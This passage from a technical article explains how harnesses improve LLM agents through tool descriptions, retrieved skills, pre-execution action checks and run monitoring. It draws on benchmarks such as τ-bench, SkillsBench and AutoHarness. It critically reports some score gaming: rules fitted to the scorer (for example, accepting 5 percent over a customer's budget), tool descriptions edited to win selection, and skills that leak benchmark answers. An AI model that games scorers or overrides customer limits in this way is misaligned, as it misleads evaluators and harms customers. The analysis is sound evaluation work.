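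None of these studies gives a universal limit. The descriptions produced by Lu and colleagues' system averaged 189 tokens, up from 153, and did better than EasyTool's, which averaged 83. It is sensible to add a rule only when failed runs or the policy require it, and then to rerun both the tasks that failed and those that used to succeed. It is best to test all the tools together, because improving one tool's description may lead the model to call it instead of another. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that some edits to a tool's description greatly increase how often models choose it, even though the tool itself has not changed.

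### Written by people or by models

Anthropic advises developers to describe a tool as they would to a new colleague, spelling out special formats and terms they take for granted. It also had Claude rewrite its internal tools for Slack and Asana using recorded runs. On held-out tasks, the rewritten tools did better than the versions its researchers had written.

Success depends heavily on which model edits the tool descriptions. In Lu and colleagues' system, DocsChisel, a language model diagnoses failed runs and then adds, removes or rewords information about each tool. GPT-4o solved 56 percent of held-out data-analysis tasks when Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the descriptions, 36 percent when GLM-5 did and 21 percent when GPT-4o itself did. Across all settings, the system raised success by an average of 96 percent in relative terms, but success in several domains was low to begin with. Editing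 took almost 13 minutes per tool and required tasks with known correct outcomes.

### Rules that are wrong, ignored or fitted to the scorer

A wrong rule is harder to notice than a missing one. A missing rule often produces an error message that someone can find later, but the model may obey a wrong rule and never make the call that would have worked. Guo, Dong and colleagues found a tool for rating how walkable a place is whose documentation listed "movie, series, episode" as the possible output formats, evidently copied from a film database. Their trained documentation writer corrected this from the tool's schema alone, though they concede that the writer may invent limits that the server does not enforce. Testing one legal call at the edge of each stated limit and one call just beyond it would expose many such errors.

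Rules also go out of date when a tool changes. DBBench's schema card imitates the benchmark's naming procedure, so it would be wrong if that procedure changed. Reading the names from the database itself would be safer. Advice on how to write for models may also go out of date. EasyTool rewrites tool descriptions with prompts that its developers tuned for ChatGPT and Vicuna-30B. With GPT-4.1, its descriptions did worse than the originals on one benchmark, which Guo, Dong and colleagues attribute to the age of the prompts. But the rewritten descriptions did better than the originals on another benchmark, so age is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

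A model can also have the right rule in its input and break it. τ-bench puts the shop's entire policy in the system prompt, but *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) documents a retail run in which the agent violated it. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) gave a list of additional tools to two models that operate a computer through its screen. With the tools, the model that reasons before acting did better and the other did worse. The model that did worse used the tools in only 14 percent of the tasks where they were applicable, and in two tasks it invented 97 tool names. Even the reasoning model used them in only 24 percent of applicable tasks.

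The third kind of bad rule raises the score without describing the environment. Life-Harness contains two possible examples, both in other layers. One is a tip for WebShop that a price about 5 percent over budget can be acceptable, but a real customer with a $100 limit has not agreed to pay $105. The other turns an empty result in DBBench into 0 "when the evaluator expects zero". In SQL, an empty sum means there was nothing to add up, which for some purposes is different from a total of zero. Held-out tasks do not reveal this problem, because they use the same scorer. A reviewer can check whether the policy or the tool's behaviour would still support each rule if the scorer were replaced.

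### When a rule belongs in code

A rule is better enforced in code if a program can determine from the proposed call and the available records whether the agent is about to break it. Enforcing it in code matters most when the action is hard to undo or the model has already ignored the written rule. For example, a program can easily check whether a cancellation reason is one of the two permitted ones. But the model has to learn from the conversation whether the customer would rather keep the kettle, so it needs a rule about that in words.

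Many rules should be both stated in the description and checked when the model makes a call. Life-Harness states the two cancellation reasons in the description and checks them before the call reaches the database. Anthropic likewise recommends describing the expected inputs and enforcing them. A model that follows the description doesn't use a step on a call that would be blocked, and the check catches invalid calls from a model that ignores it.

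## Retrieving written procedures for the task at hand

A tool description covers one tool, but many tasks require several tools in the right order. In τ²-bench's telecom domain, for example, a customer may lose service because of an unpaid bill. An agent can know exactly what each tool does and still stop once the customer has paid, which leaves the line suspended. Life-Harness stores the whole procedure as a skill, a short written strategy for a recurring subtask. The steps come from Xu and colleagues, but the wording here is illustrative:

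1. Look up the customer's bills and find the overdue ones.
2. Send a payment request for one overdue bill.
3. Wait for the customer to pay, and check that the payment went through.
4. Once no overdue bill remains, resume the line.
5. Ask the customer to restart the phone.

The contract layer sets limits on individual steps, such as allowing only one bill to await payment at a time, and the skill gives the order of the steps.

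### From recorded runs to the model's input

Skills start as recorded runs on training tasks. In Life-Harness a language model, GPT-5.5, reads these runs and looks for subtasks that the solver repeatedly handles badly. It then distils a procedure from them, keeping the steps that apply to any customer and leaving out the details of one case. (Distillation in this sense produces text. The training method of the same name changes a model's weights.)

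The harness keeps the skills in a library and, in several environments, sorts them by kind of task. In ALFWorld, code first identifies whether the task is to heat, clean or find something, then considers only skills of that type. WebShop's skills are sorted by product category and DBBench's by type of SQL request. A search formula ranks the remaining skills by how well they match the task description, and the harness puts the best match into the system prompt before the run begins. After that, the harness relies on the model to follow the skill.

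Removing this layer and keeping the other three lowered telecom accuracy from 90 to about 74 percent, a relative drop of 17.4 percent. The relative drop was 15.9 percent in retail and 14.1 in OS, but only 3.1 in DBBench, 2.2 in WebShop and 1.0 in ALFWorld. The telecom figure may understate how much the billing procedure helps, because the trajectory layer adds nearly the same steps when the agent looks up a customer with overdue bills.

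Earlier agents worked similarly, though the skills of Voyager, the Minecraft agent, were programs. ExpeL (2023) had a language model extract lessons in plain English from successful and failed runs, and gave the agent these lessons along with successful runs on similar tasks. Life-Harness's skills are closer to ExpeL's lessons than to Voyager's programs. Many coding agents now use a format from Anthropic in which a skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md. The file contains a name, a one-line description and the instructions, and the folder may also hold scripts and reference material. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million published skills, including some duplicates.

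### Scoring three skills by hand

Life-Harness ranks skills with BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s. It scores a text by the words it shares with the request. Several versions exist, and Xu and colleagues do not specify theirs. The version in the search library Lucene, as Lù (2024) gives it in *BM25S*, is

$$\mathrm{score}(Q,D) = \sum_{q \in Q} \mathrm{IDF}(q)\,\frac{f(q,D)}{f(q,D) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

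$$\mathrm{IDF}(q) = \ln\left(1 + \frac{N - n(q) + 0.5}{n(q) + 0.5}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the request, $q$ is a word in it, and $D$ is a skill. $f(q,D)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the skill, $|D|$ is the skill's length in words, and $L$ is the average length of all $N$ skills. $n(q)$ is the number of skills that contain the word, and IDF (inverse document frequency) gives the word more weight when this number is small.

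The fraction grows as a word is repeated but never reaches 1, and $k_1$ sets how quickly it levels off. The constant $b$ controls the correction for length. *Integrating the Probabilistic Models BM25/BM25F into Lucene* (2009) explains that length has no effect when $b$ is 0 and that the correction applies in full when $b$ is 1. Some versions multiply every score by $k_1 + 1$, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

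Suppose the library holds three toy skills:

- Billing (12 words): "Suspended line, overdue bill: check bill, request payment, wait, resume line, reboot."
- Roaming (8 words): "Service abroad: enable line roaming, activate data roaming."
- Data (10 words): "Slow data: check line usage, confirm price, refuel data, retest."

A customer writes, "My line has no service and I have an overdue bill." Removing the common words leaves "line", "service", "overdue" and "bill". The average skill has 10 words. Common settings are $k_1 = 1.5$ and $b = 0.75$.

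"Bill" occurs in one skill of three, so its IDF is $\ln(1 + 2.5/1.5) = 0.98$. "Service" and "overdue" also occur in one skill each and get the same weight. "Line" occurs in all three and gets only $\ln(1 + 0.5/3.5) = 0.13$. For the billing skill, the second term of the denominator is $1.5 \times (0.25 + 0.75 \times 12/10) = 1.725$. "Bill" occurs there twice, so it contributes $0.98 \times 2/(2 + 1.725) = 0.53$. The other contributions follow in the same way:

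| Skill | line | service | overdue | bill | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.07 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Roaming | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Data | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The billing skill clearly scores highest. But a customer who has forgotten the bill might write only, "My line has no service." The billing skill then scores 0.07 while the roaming skill still scores 0.49, so the harness inserts advice about travelling abroad for a customer who is at home with an unpaid bill. This happens because BM25 can match only the words in the request, and the customer doesn't know the cause and so doesn't mention the bill.

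### One skill or several

The formula could return any number of skills, but Xu and colleagues insert only the first, to keep irrelevant ones out of the model's input. In the example, the second and third skills would be distractions. Xu and colleagues do not report a comparison with inserting two or three skills, so the choice is based on this reasoning and on evidence from elsewhere.

Some of that evidence comes from SkillsBench, which tests agents with and without skills that people selected for each task. Scores rose by 18.0 percentage points on tasks with one skill, 19.0 on tasks with two or three, and 10.1 on tasks with four or more. This suggests that a few skills do no harm if all of them are relevant, although tasks with many skills may differ in other ways.

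A single skill can also be insufficient, because many telecom tasks combine several faults and the skill for one will not repair the rest. Life-Harness tries to address this with a skill for multiple causes, which instructs the agent to keep looking if the symptom persists after a repair. A procedure may also depend on a second one whose text does not resemble the request. *Graph-of-Skills* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) records such dependencies in a graph and retrieves connected skills together. With GPT-5.2 Codex on SkillsBench, this raised the average reward by 7.0 points and reduced token use by 56.7 percent compared with loading every skill.

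The benefit of building the graph itself is less clear. *CaSKG* (Li, 2026) estimated how reliable each link was before using it, and got the best score with all six models tested on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. But *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (2026) found that a graph did not improve retrieval from a company's 690 skills. For a library of a dozen procedures, writing any prerequisite into the skill that needs it is simpler than building a graph.

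### Letting the model choose

In Life-Harness, the model does not choose which skill it receives. Most coding agents instead use what *Two Birds with One Stone* (2026) calls progressive disclosure. The agent first sees only the skills' names and short descriptions, and the full text of a skill enters its input when it opens that skill. This saves tokens and lets the model choose a skill partway through a run, for instance after it has discovered the overdue bill, but the model can also overlook the skill.

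Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, measured how much is lost at each stage. They ran 84 SkillsBench tasks three times under each condition and collected 34,198 public skills as a realistic library. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
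| Curated skills, model decides what to load | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Model searches the library, curated skills included | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Model searches the library, curated skills removed | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

When Claude could choose whether to load skills, it loaded all the curated ones in only 49 percent of runs. With irrelevant skills added, that share fell to 31 percent and its success rate fell to 43.5 percent. Instructing Claude and Qwen to load skills therefore helped, as long as the right skills were available. Kimi loaded skills far more readily and gained nothing from the instruction. Li and colleagues, using newer models and mostly a different harness, concluded that finding the skill was usually not the main obstacle, so this problem may be shrinking.

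Searches of a large skill library often miss the relevant skills. Liu, Ji and colleagues found that a single search by meaning, with the task description as the query, returned 38.1 percent of the curated skills in its first three results. The share rose to 56.8 percent when Claude could reword its queries and inspect the results, but was only 24.1 percent when BM25 was its sole search tool. BM25 is therefore a poor choice for searching tens of thousands of skills by different authors. It suits Life-Harness better, because each library is small and covers one environment whose vocabulary is largely fixed. In *SkillRet*, Kang, Cho and Kim (2026) tested many other search models on 4,392 requests and also found that standard ones performed poorly. Training improved the results, probably because the trained models learned to pick out the few relevant words in a long request.

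A model that retrieves the right kind of skill may still do worse with it. Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, gave models a BM25 search over nine coding skills and ran each programming exercise with and without it. Their measure covers only the $n$ tasks for which the model retrieved a skill. If the skills turned $b$ failures into successes and $c$ successes into failures, the effect is

$$\frac{b - c}{n}$$

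The usual comparison, between tasks where a model retrieved a skill and tasks where it did not, can be badly misleading. In one sample of 80 exercises, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 31.6 points higher on the tasks where it retrieved a skill, because it had looked up skills for the easier exercises. On those same tasks, it scored 9.1 points higher with search switched off. Across three samples of 13 models, search lowered the score in 27 of 39 such same-task comparisons. Many models can solve these short exercises unaided, so a generic skill helped little.

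### Curated and self-written skills

SkillsBench reports more favourable results, because its tasks call for specialist knowledge. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, from finance to cybersecurity, and a program checks every result. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on each task three times with curated skills and three times without. With skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics and operations research, at 9.7.

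In one task, agents had to build pivot tables in a spreadsheet. Without skills, they loaded the data correctly but failed to create the tables, and succeeded in 1.9 percent of runs. With a step-by-step guide to the relevant programming library, they succeeded in 40.7 percent. Among the ten tasks that gained most, the useful skills often included a working script or the name of the right data source. Tasks with short or medium-length instructions gained about 20 points, while the five tasks with the longest instructions gained 0.7.

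Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills. One session studied the task and wrote the skill without solving the task, and a fresh session then used it. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Agent | No skills | Self-written | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

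*SoK* (2026) summarises an earlier version of the benchmark, in which self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points. The two figures are not directly comparable because the models differ and, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes, the tasks differ between versions.

The new losses have several causes, and bad advice is only one of them. In 10 of 12 runs that Li and colleagues examined from Codex and Gemini CLI, the solving session never mentioned the skills at all. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skill used up time needed for the task. Other skills turned a guess into an instruction. One asserted that a 3D scan was in millimetres and included a script that converted the units, and the agent ran it without question. (The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept this reading too.)

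These results are not evidence against the way Life-Harness obtains its skills, because the agents in SkillsBench wrote theirs before anyone had attempted the task and had no scores to learn from. Life-Harness has GPT-5.5 work from scored runs on many training tasks, and keeps an edited harness only if the solver then does better. Experience with the task also seems to have helped when Liu, Ji and colleagues let Claude attempt each task, judge its own work and rewrite the retrieved skills before a fresh attempt. Its success rate rose from 40.1 to 48.2 percent when the library contained the curated skills, but stayed at about 38 percent when it did not, so rewriting did not make up for missing knowledge. The method also requires an additional attempt at every task.

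### How a skill can do harm

The most obvious danger is retrieving irrelevant procedures. With the curated skills removed from the library, Kimi and Qwen scored 2.0 and 0.8 points lower than with no skills, though differences this small could be chance. A harness should be able to insert nothing when it finds nothing relevant. Life-Harness does this for OS tasks by requiring a minimum BM25 score, and such a threshold is easy to add elsewhere.

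Skills can also become outdated or contradict the rest of the input. In Life-Harness's airline tasks, the limit of one travel certificate per reservation appears in the booking tool's description, in a skill and in the code that checks bookings. If the airline began to allow two, a developer who updated only the description would leave the model with conflicting instructions, and the code would keep rejecting valid bookings. SkillsBench doesn't measure this problem. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping each limit in one place, having the skill refer to it, and rerunning the relevant tasks whenever a policy or tool changes.

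A skill may give away the answer to a benchmark task. In the clearest success of a self-written skill in SkillsBench, the task was to repair an unstable web page, and the skill named the faulty components and every element that the test would check. Li and colleagues reject curated skills that contain file names, numbers or commands specific to the solution, but Liu, Ji and colleagues consider some of the accepted skills too close to the solution. For a task about counting flood days, three skills together supplied the data source, the address of the flood thresholds and the code for counting. Part of the 16.6-point average gain may therefore reflect skills that fit their tasks unusually well.

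Life-Harness is safer in this respect because its skills come from training tasks and its scores come from held-out tasks. In telecom, however, the tasks in both sets combine faults from the same list. A help desk needs a skill for each fault, but the telecom score is weak evidence of how well Life-Harness would handle faults that never occurred in training.

Finally, the procedure may be correct but too hard for the agent to carry out, and weaker models often fail to follow even simple ones. Thirteen of SkillsBench's 87 tasks had lower success rates with skills. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four runs out of 54. In some of these tasks the skill prescribed an elaborate optimisation method where a simple one would have worked, and in others it required software that the agent could not debug. Li and colleagues recommend stating when a procedure applies, what resources it is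 likely to need and which simpler method to use if it fails. Similarly, the telecom skill should include instructions for customers who cannot pay or whose contract has expired. The five steps cannot restore the line in either case, and the agent has to transfer customers with expired contracts to a human.

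## Checking and repairing actions before they are executed

Tool descriptions and skills help only if the model follows them. The action layer avoids this dependence because it acts on what the model proposes. Xu and colleagues write its operation as

$$z_t = \mathrm{REALIZEACTION}(a_t, \tau_t, s_t), \qquad z_t \in \{\mathrm{EXEC}(a_t), \mathrm{BLOCK}(m_t)\}$$

The layer takes the proposed action $a_t$, the trajectory $\tau_t$ and the environment's state $s_t$, and either executes the action or returns a message $m_t$ explaining the refusal. The formula leaves out repairs, although Life-Harness makes many, so the executed action sometimes differs slightly from the one the model wrote. The layer mattered most in airline and OS, where removing it reduced accuracy by about 60 percent in relative terms.

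### Four ways to deal with a bad action

A harness can rescue a call, correct it, block it or prevent the model from writing it in the first place. The examples here are illustrative:

| Operation | What the model writes | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Call rescue | A shell command as ordinary text, with no tool call | Extracts the command and submits it as a tool call |
| Canonicalisation | "put mug 1 on desk 1", where the environment accepts only "put mug 1 in/on desk 1" | Submits the accepted form |
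| Blocking | A booking that uses two travel certificates | Withholds the call and explains the rule |
| Constrained generation | Only calls in a valid format | Rules out invalid text while the model is writing |

In OS tasks, Life-Harness recovers commands written as JSON, in XML-like tags, with named or positional arguments, or without formatting. In DBBench, it can also recover a final answer that breaks off partway. Recovering a command is reasonable when the text contains only one and the model evidently meant to run it. But a model may also mention a command to warn against it, and code that searches text for commands can't always distinguish these cases, so recovered commands should go through the same checks as any others. Life-Harness rejects shell commands and SQL that match dangerous patterns, though no list of patterns will catch every harmful command.

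Canonicalisation replaces a slightly wrong action with the admissible action it clearly corresponds to. In ALFWorld, Life-Harness compares the proposed action with those currently allowed and substitutes a close match only if the verbs are compatible. Without that condition, it could change "open drawer 1" to "close drawer 1", which differs by only a few letters. In WebShop, the harness matches a slightly wrong click to an option on the page and removes budget words from search queries. In DBBench, it adds missing backticks around column names but leaves quoted text unchanged, because editing it would alter the value being searched for.

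This idea predates Life-Harness. In 2022, *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* had models such as GPT-3 write plans for household tasks in free text. A second, smaller model then replaced each step with the admissible action closest in meaning. The simulator could execute many more of the revised plans, but human judges found a trade-off between making plans executable and keeping them correct. Xu and colleagues try to limit this risk by instructing the editing model not to override the solver when the right action is ambiguous.

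Blocking suits actions that would fail or break a rule and have no single obvious correction. For example, Life-Harness stops the agent from resuming a phone line while the customer has overdue bills. In DBBench, if a task requires a change to the database, the agent cannot submit its final answer until a change has succeeded. A good block message gives the next step. When the agent tries to enable roaming for an account that already has it, Life-Harness directs the agent to the roaming setting on the customer's phone.

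### Restricting what the model can write

Life-Harness's inventory contains the first three operations but not constrained generation, which works inside the model's decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a probability distribution $p$. At each step, the harness computes the set $A$ of tokens that could still lead to a valid call and removes all others:

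$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \ \text{ for } v \in A, \qquad p'(v) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

The weights stay the same, so the model is still frozen. To do this, a developer needs either control over decoding or a provider that offers it as a setting.

A valid format doesn't make the content right. For example, the shop's cancellation tool accepts only "no longer needed" and "ordered by mistake" as reasons. If each reason is, for simplicity, a single token, the model without the constraint would write "changed her mind" with probability 0.90, "no longer needed" with 0.06 and "ordered by mistake" with 0.04. The constraint removes the first option and raises the others to 0.60 and 0.40. Every call is now valid, but two in five give a reason that the customer never gave. A block message would have used a step but let the model reconsider.

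Researchers disagree about whether such constraints also harm reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, and that stricter formats generally did more damage. Some of the loss occurred because, on one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, which then came too late to help. The company dottxt, which makes software for constrained generation, repeated some of the tests with better-matched prompts and found that the constrained model did better.

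Later results are mixed. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) reported gains of up to 4 percent from constrained decoding, even in school mathematics. *CRANE* (2025) found that strict grammars reduce reasoning ability, and gained up to 10 percentage points by leaving the reasoning free and constraining only the formal parts of the output. These findings are compatible if most of the harm comes from leaving the model no room to think before it answers. Similarly, Yao and colleagues found that in τ-bench's retail domain, models that acted through plain text consistently did better when they could write a thought before each action. The safest arrangement is therefore to let the model reason freely and constrain only the call that follows.

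### An airline booking, check by check

In the earlier example, Mia Li has three bags and two certificates. If the fare is $280, two bags are free and a third costs $50, she owes $330. The model proposes a booking that omits the baggage fee and exceeds the limit on certificates. It lists no paid bags and takes $250 from one certificate and $30 from the other.

Life-Harness checks the call before it reaches the database. The rules are from its inventory, and the booking is invented:

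| Check | Proposed booking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At most five passengers | One | Pass |
| Flights connect, are open for booking and have enough seats | One open flight with free seats | Pass |
| No payment method appears twice | Two different certificates | Pass |
| At most one certificate | Two | Fail |
| At most one credit card | None | Pass |
| At most three gift cards | None | Pass |
| Correct baggage fee | No paid bags, but one is due | Fail |
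| Payments equal the total price | $280 of $330 | Fail |

The model then receives a block message in place of a confirmation. Worded for this example, it might read:

> The booking was not submitted. A reservation can use only one travel certificate, but this booking uses two. The customer has three bags and two are free, so she must pay for one. The total is $330, but the payments add up to $280. Ask the customer how she would like to pay.

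Listing all the errors at once helps. If the code stopped at the first one, the agent would need more steps to discover the baggage fee and the wrong total.

The harness could have removed a certificate itself, but nothing in the call shows which one Mia Li would rather keep, so the model has to ask her. After she answers, the model proposes a call with one paid bag, $250 from the larger certificate and $80 from her credit card, and this call passes every check.

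Some of these checks matter more than others because τ-bench's tools already enforce part of the policy. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns "Error: payment not found". Yao and colleagues left other rules to the agent, including the number of bags to charge for. Checking that number therefore prevents a wrong reservation that the tool would have accepted, whereas blocking an unknown card replaces the tool's error message with a perhaps clearer one.

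The policy also requires explicit agreement, which the listed checks do not cover. The price has just risen by $50, so the model should ask again before booking. If it doesn't, the booking can still earn full marks, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

### What the checker may read

The baggage check depends on Mia Li's membership status and cabin class, which the model gets only by calling the right tool. But the checker receives the environment's state $s_t$ as well as the trajectory. If the model never looked up the customer's profile, the message about two free bags gives it a fact it would otherwise have had to look up.

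For an airline this is an advantage, as there is no reason for its software to withhold the baggage allowance. It does complicate comparisons, however. If one agent has a checker with full access to the database and another has none, the difference in their scores reflects extra information as well as better use of the model. The sources of a check's facts fall into four groups:

| Where the fact comes from | Example | Effect of using it |
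|---|---|---|
| The proposed call | Number of passengers | Adds no facts about the customer |
| The trajectory | A fare that the agent has already looked up | Reminds the model of something it has seen |
| State that the agent could look up | Membership status | Adds information and may save a step |
| Material hidden from every agent | The annotated goal state of a test task | Gives away the answer |

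Xu and colleagues forbid the last kind. A developer who also wants to exclude the third can have the checker require the missing lookup with a message such as "Read the customer's profile before booking", which enforces the rule without revealing the allowance. Removing the numbers from the message is not enough, because an agent could propose zero, one and two paid bags in turn until a call passed. Alternatively, the developer can run the tasks a second time with a checker that reads only the trajectory, and report both scores.

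### A filter that the model writes itself

In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Flash write checks for its own later moves, because illegal moves had caused 78 percent of its losses in a chess competition between language models. The model wrote a legality filter for each of 145 text-based games, including chess, Sudoku and Minesweeper. The researchers left out games played in free conversation. They also removed lists of legal moves from the observations, since a filter could simply have copied them.

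For each game, the model writes two functions. One proposes a move from the text of the board, and the other takes a board and a move and returns true if the move is legal. Neither can read hidden state. Development then proceeds in rounds:

1. The code plays in ten copies of the game at once, for up to 1,000 steps. A run stops when the code makes an illegal move or crashes.
2. A critic receives up to five failed steps with their error messages and summarises what went wrong.
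3. The model revises the code. If the filter accepted an illegal move, it revises both functions. If the filter correctly rejected the move, it revises only the function that proposed it.
4. The new version joins a tree of earlier ones, scored by the share of its moves that were legal. A sampling method picks the next version to revise, favouring high scores but sometimes trying others.

The search ends when every move is legal or time runs out. Across the 32 games later used for matches, it took 14.5 rounds on average. Simple dice games took one round, chess took 64, and a small-board variant of the game Breakthrough took 136.

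During play, Gemini proposes a move and the filter checks it. If the move fails, the harness prompts Gemini again with a warning that the move was illegal. In Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026), Carter Wendelken, one of the developers, describes the filter as a partial model of the world. A full model would predict the next position, but the filter predicts only whether the move is valid, and Gemini handles strategy. Wendelken also explains why a model whose moves are legal 90 percent of the time will lose most games. The team allowed no second chance after an illegal move reached the game, so such a model would get through 40 moves without an illegal one only $0.9^{40}$, or 1.5 percent, of the time. A model whose moves are legal 99 percent of the time would do so in 67 percent of games.

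On fresh test runs, all 145 filters reached 100 percent legal moves. They did not quite manage this in actual play, where some illegal moves remained in seven of the 16 one-player games. Perhaps Gemini's own moves led to positions, or used notation, that had not come up in the test runs. These are some of the games that improved:

| Game | Legal moves, Flash alone (%) | Legal moves with filter (%) | Reward, Flash alone | Reward with filter |
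|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 68.0 | 98.3 | 0.325 | 0.782 |
| Rush Hour | 82.2 | 97.2 | 0.688 | 1.000 |
| Minesweeper | 88.7 | 100.0 | 0.637 | 0.686 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 84.7 | 96.6 | 0.107 | 0.162 |

Across all 16 one-player games, the filter raised Flash's average reward from 0.673 to 0.745, compared with 0.707 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro without a filter. In 16 two-player games, Flash with the filter won 56.3 percent of its matches against Pro and lost 38.2 percent, and it won 64.8 percent against plain Flash. Each one-player average comes from only 20 matches per game, so the result for any single game is uncertain. In Bandit, a slot-machine game, the reward fell from 0.398 to 0.208 with the filter, although nearly all moves were already legal without it.

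The filters may also be too strict. The revision rules and the score both cover illegal moves, so a filter that rejected half of all legal moves could still score 100 percent if every move it let through was legal. Wendelken says the feedback includes whether the checker was right in each instance, so the search may correct some of these mistakes, but Lou and colleagues do not report how often the filters block legal moves.

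### When code replaces the model

The same method can produce a program that chooses every move itself. Lou and colleagues tried this in the 16 one-player games, with a score that included the reward $r$, a number from 0 to 1:

$$H = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{after an illegal move} \\ 0.5 + 0.5r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Because a version that plays legally but loses still scores 0.5, the search rewards legality before skill. The search took 89.4 rounds on average. The finished programs made only legal moves and earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting and 0.635 for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Although the programs had a higher average than GPT-5.2's high setting, they did better in three games, worse in five and equally well in eight.

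Running the programs cost almost nothing, while the GPT-5.2 runs cost about $640. The Minesweeper program marks the squares that must be safe or mined, and if no safe square remains, it estimates the risk of each unknown square. It assumes the board has ten mines, so its guesses could be worse on a board with a different number. Lou and colleagues did not try two-player games, where good play requires anticipating an opponent. A customer-service agent would be even harder to replace with a program, because it has to work out from a conversation what the customer wants.

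### What a coded check can guarantee

The check keeps any reservation with two certificates out of the airline's database, provided that every booking passes through it, its code is correct and its data are up to date. This holds for any model, even one that a customer has talked into breaking the rule. Instructions and training can only make violations less likely, so a model that handles enough bookings will probably still break the rule sometimes.

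Written rules can have little effect on what a model does. When Yao and colleagues removed the whole airline policy from the model's input, GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate fell only from 10.8 to 9.6 percent, which suggests that it had made little use of the policy. GPT-4o's fell from 33.2 to 10.8 percent, so it had followed at least some of the rules. Both are old models, and current ones follow instructions much better, but they are still not guaranteed to comply.

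The guarantee covers only rules that someone has written, as the code implements them. AutoHarness's filters enforced their own rules perfectly and still allowed some illegal moves, because those rules differed slightly from the game's. Some of Life-Harness's checks are closer to good guesses than to rules of the environment. In DBBench, for example, it blocks a single-value answer after a query has clearly returned several rows. This often catches a mistake, but it could also block a correct value that the model read from those rows.

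A legal action can still be wrong. In one τ-bench task, a customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter. GPT-4o chose the wrong lamp, but the exchange broke no rule, so a legality check would have passed it. In another task, the customer wanted to exchange several items, but the shop allows only one exchange per order. The agent exchanged a single item first, which was legal at the time but made the rest of the request impossible.

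Yao and colleagues examined 36 retail runs in which GPT-4o was at fault. In 55 percent, it used a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong information, and in 25 percent it made the wrong decision. In 19 percent, it completed only part of the customer's request. An action check can catch some of the wrong arguments, such as an order number that doesn't exist. The check is of little use against omissions because the agent never proposes the missing action.

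### When false blocks cost more than they save

A false block stops an action that was legal. Let $p$ be the share of proposed actions that break a rule, $c$ the share of those that the check catches, and $f$ the share of legal actions that it blocks by mistake. If a violation costs $L$ and a false block costs $K$, the check is worthwhile as long as

$$p\,c\,L > (1-p)\,f\,K$$

Suppose that a check catches every violation but also blocks 2 percent of legal calls, and that either kind of error ruins one run. Out of 1,000 proposed bookings, the result depends on the model:

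| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal bookings, all blocked | 50 | 10 |
| Legal bookings blocked by mistake | 19 | 20 |
| Runs gained or lost overall | +31 | −10 |

The same check helps the weaker model and harms the stronger one. Under these assumptions, the check breaks even when its rate of false blocks is $p/(1-p)$, which is 5.3 percent for the weaker model and 1.0 percent for the stronger. A developer who switches to a better model should therefore retest the old checks.

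A wrong action and a false block rarely cost the same. If a wrong booking costs $200 to undo and a false block costs $5 because a human agent takes over, the check saves money for the stronger model until it blocks about 40 percent of legal calls. But if the tool would have rejected the bad call anyway, blocking it saves very little, and even occasional false blocks may cost more than the check saves. Strict checks are therefore best reserved for actions that the environment would accept and that are hard to reverse.

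To estimate $f$, a developer can replay successful runs and see which actions the checks block. Xu and colleagues' editing model also has to look for valid actions that the harness blocks. Some false blocks will remain, and they are particularly harmful because the same code rejects the same action on every retry. A harness therefore needs a fallback, such as a transfer to a human after two refusals. Where mistakes do little harm, it can be more lenient from the start. In ALFWorld, Life-Harness lets the environment respond to the first few invalid actions and starts blocking them only after a set number.

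## Watching the run and intervening when it stalls

An agent can take one legal action after another and still get nowhere. In ALFWorld, it may open and close the same microwave until its 50 steps are gone. A check on single actions misses this, so the trajectory layer looks at the run as a whole. After each step it computes

$$r_t = \mathrm{REGULATETRAJECTORY}(\tau_t, a_t, o_{t+1}, b_t), \qquad b_t = B - t - 1$$

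from the trajectory, the latest action, its result and the number of steps left, $b_t$. The output $r_t$ can be empty. Otherwise it is text for the model's next input, and in a few cases the harness also chooses the next action itself.

### Why failures reinforce themselves

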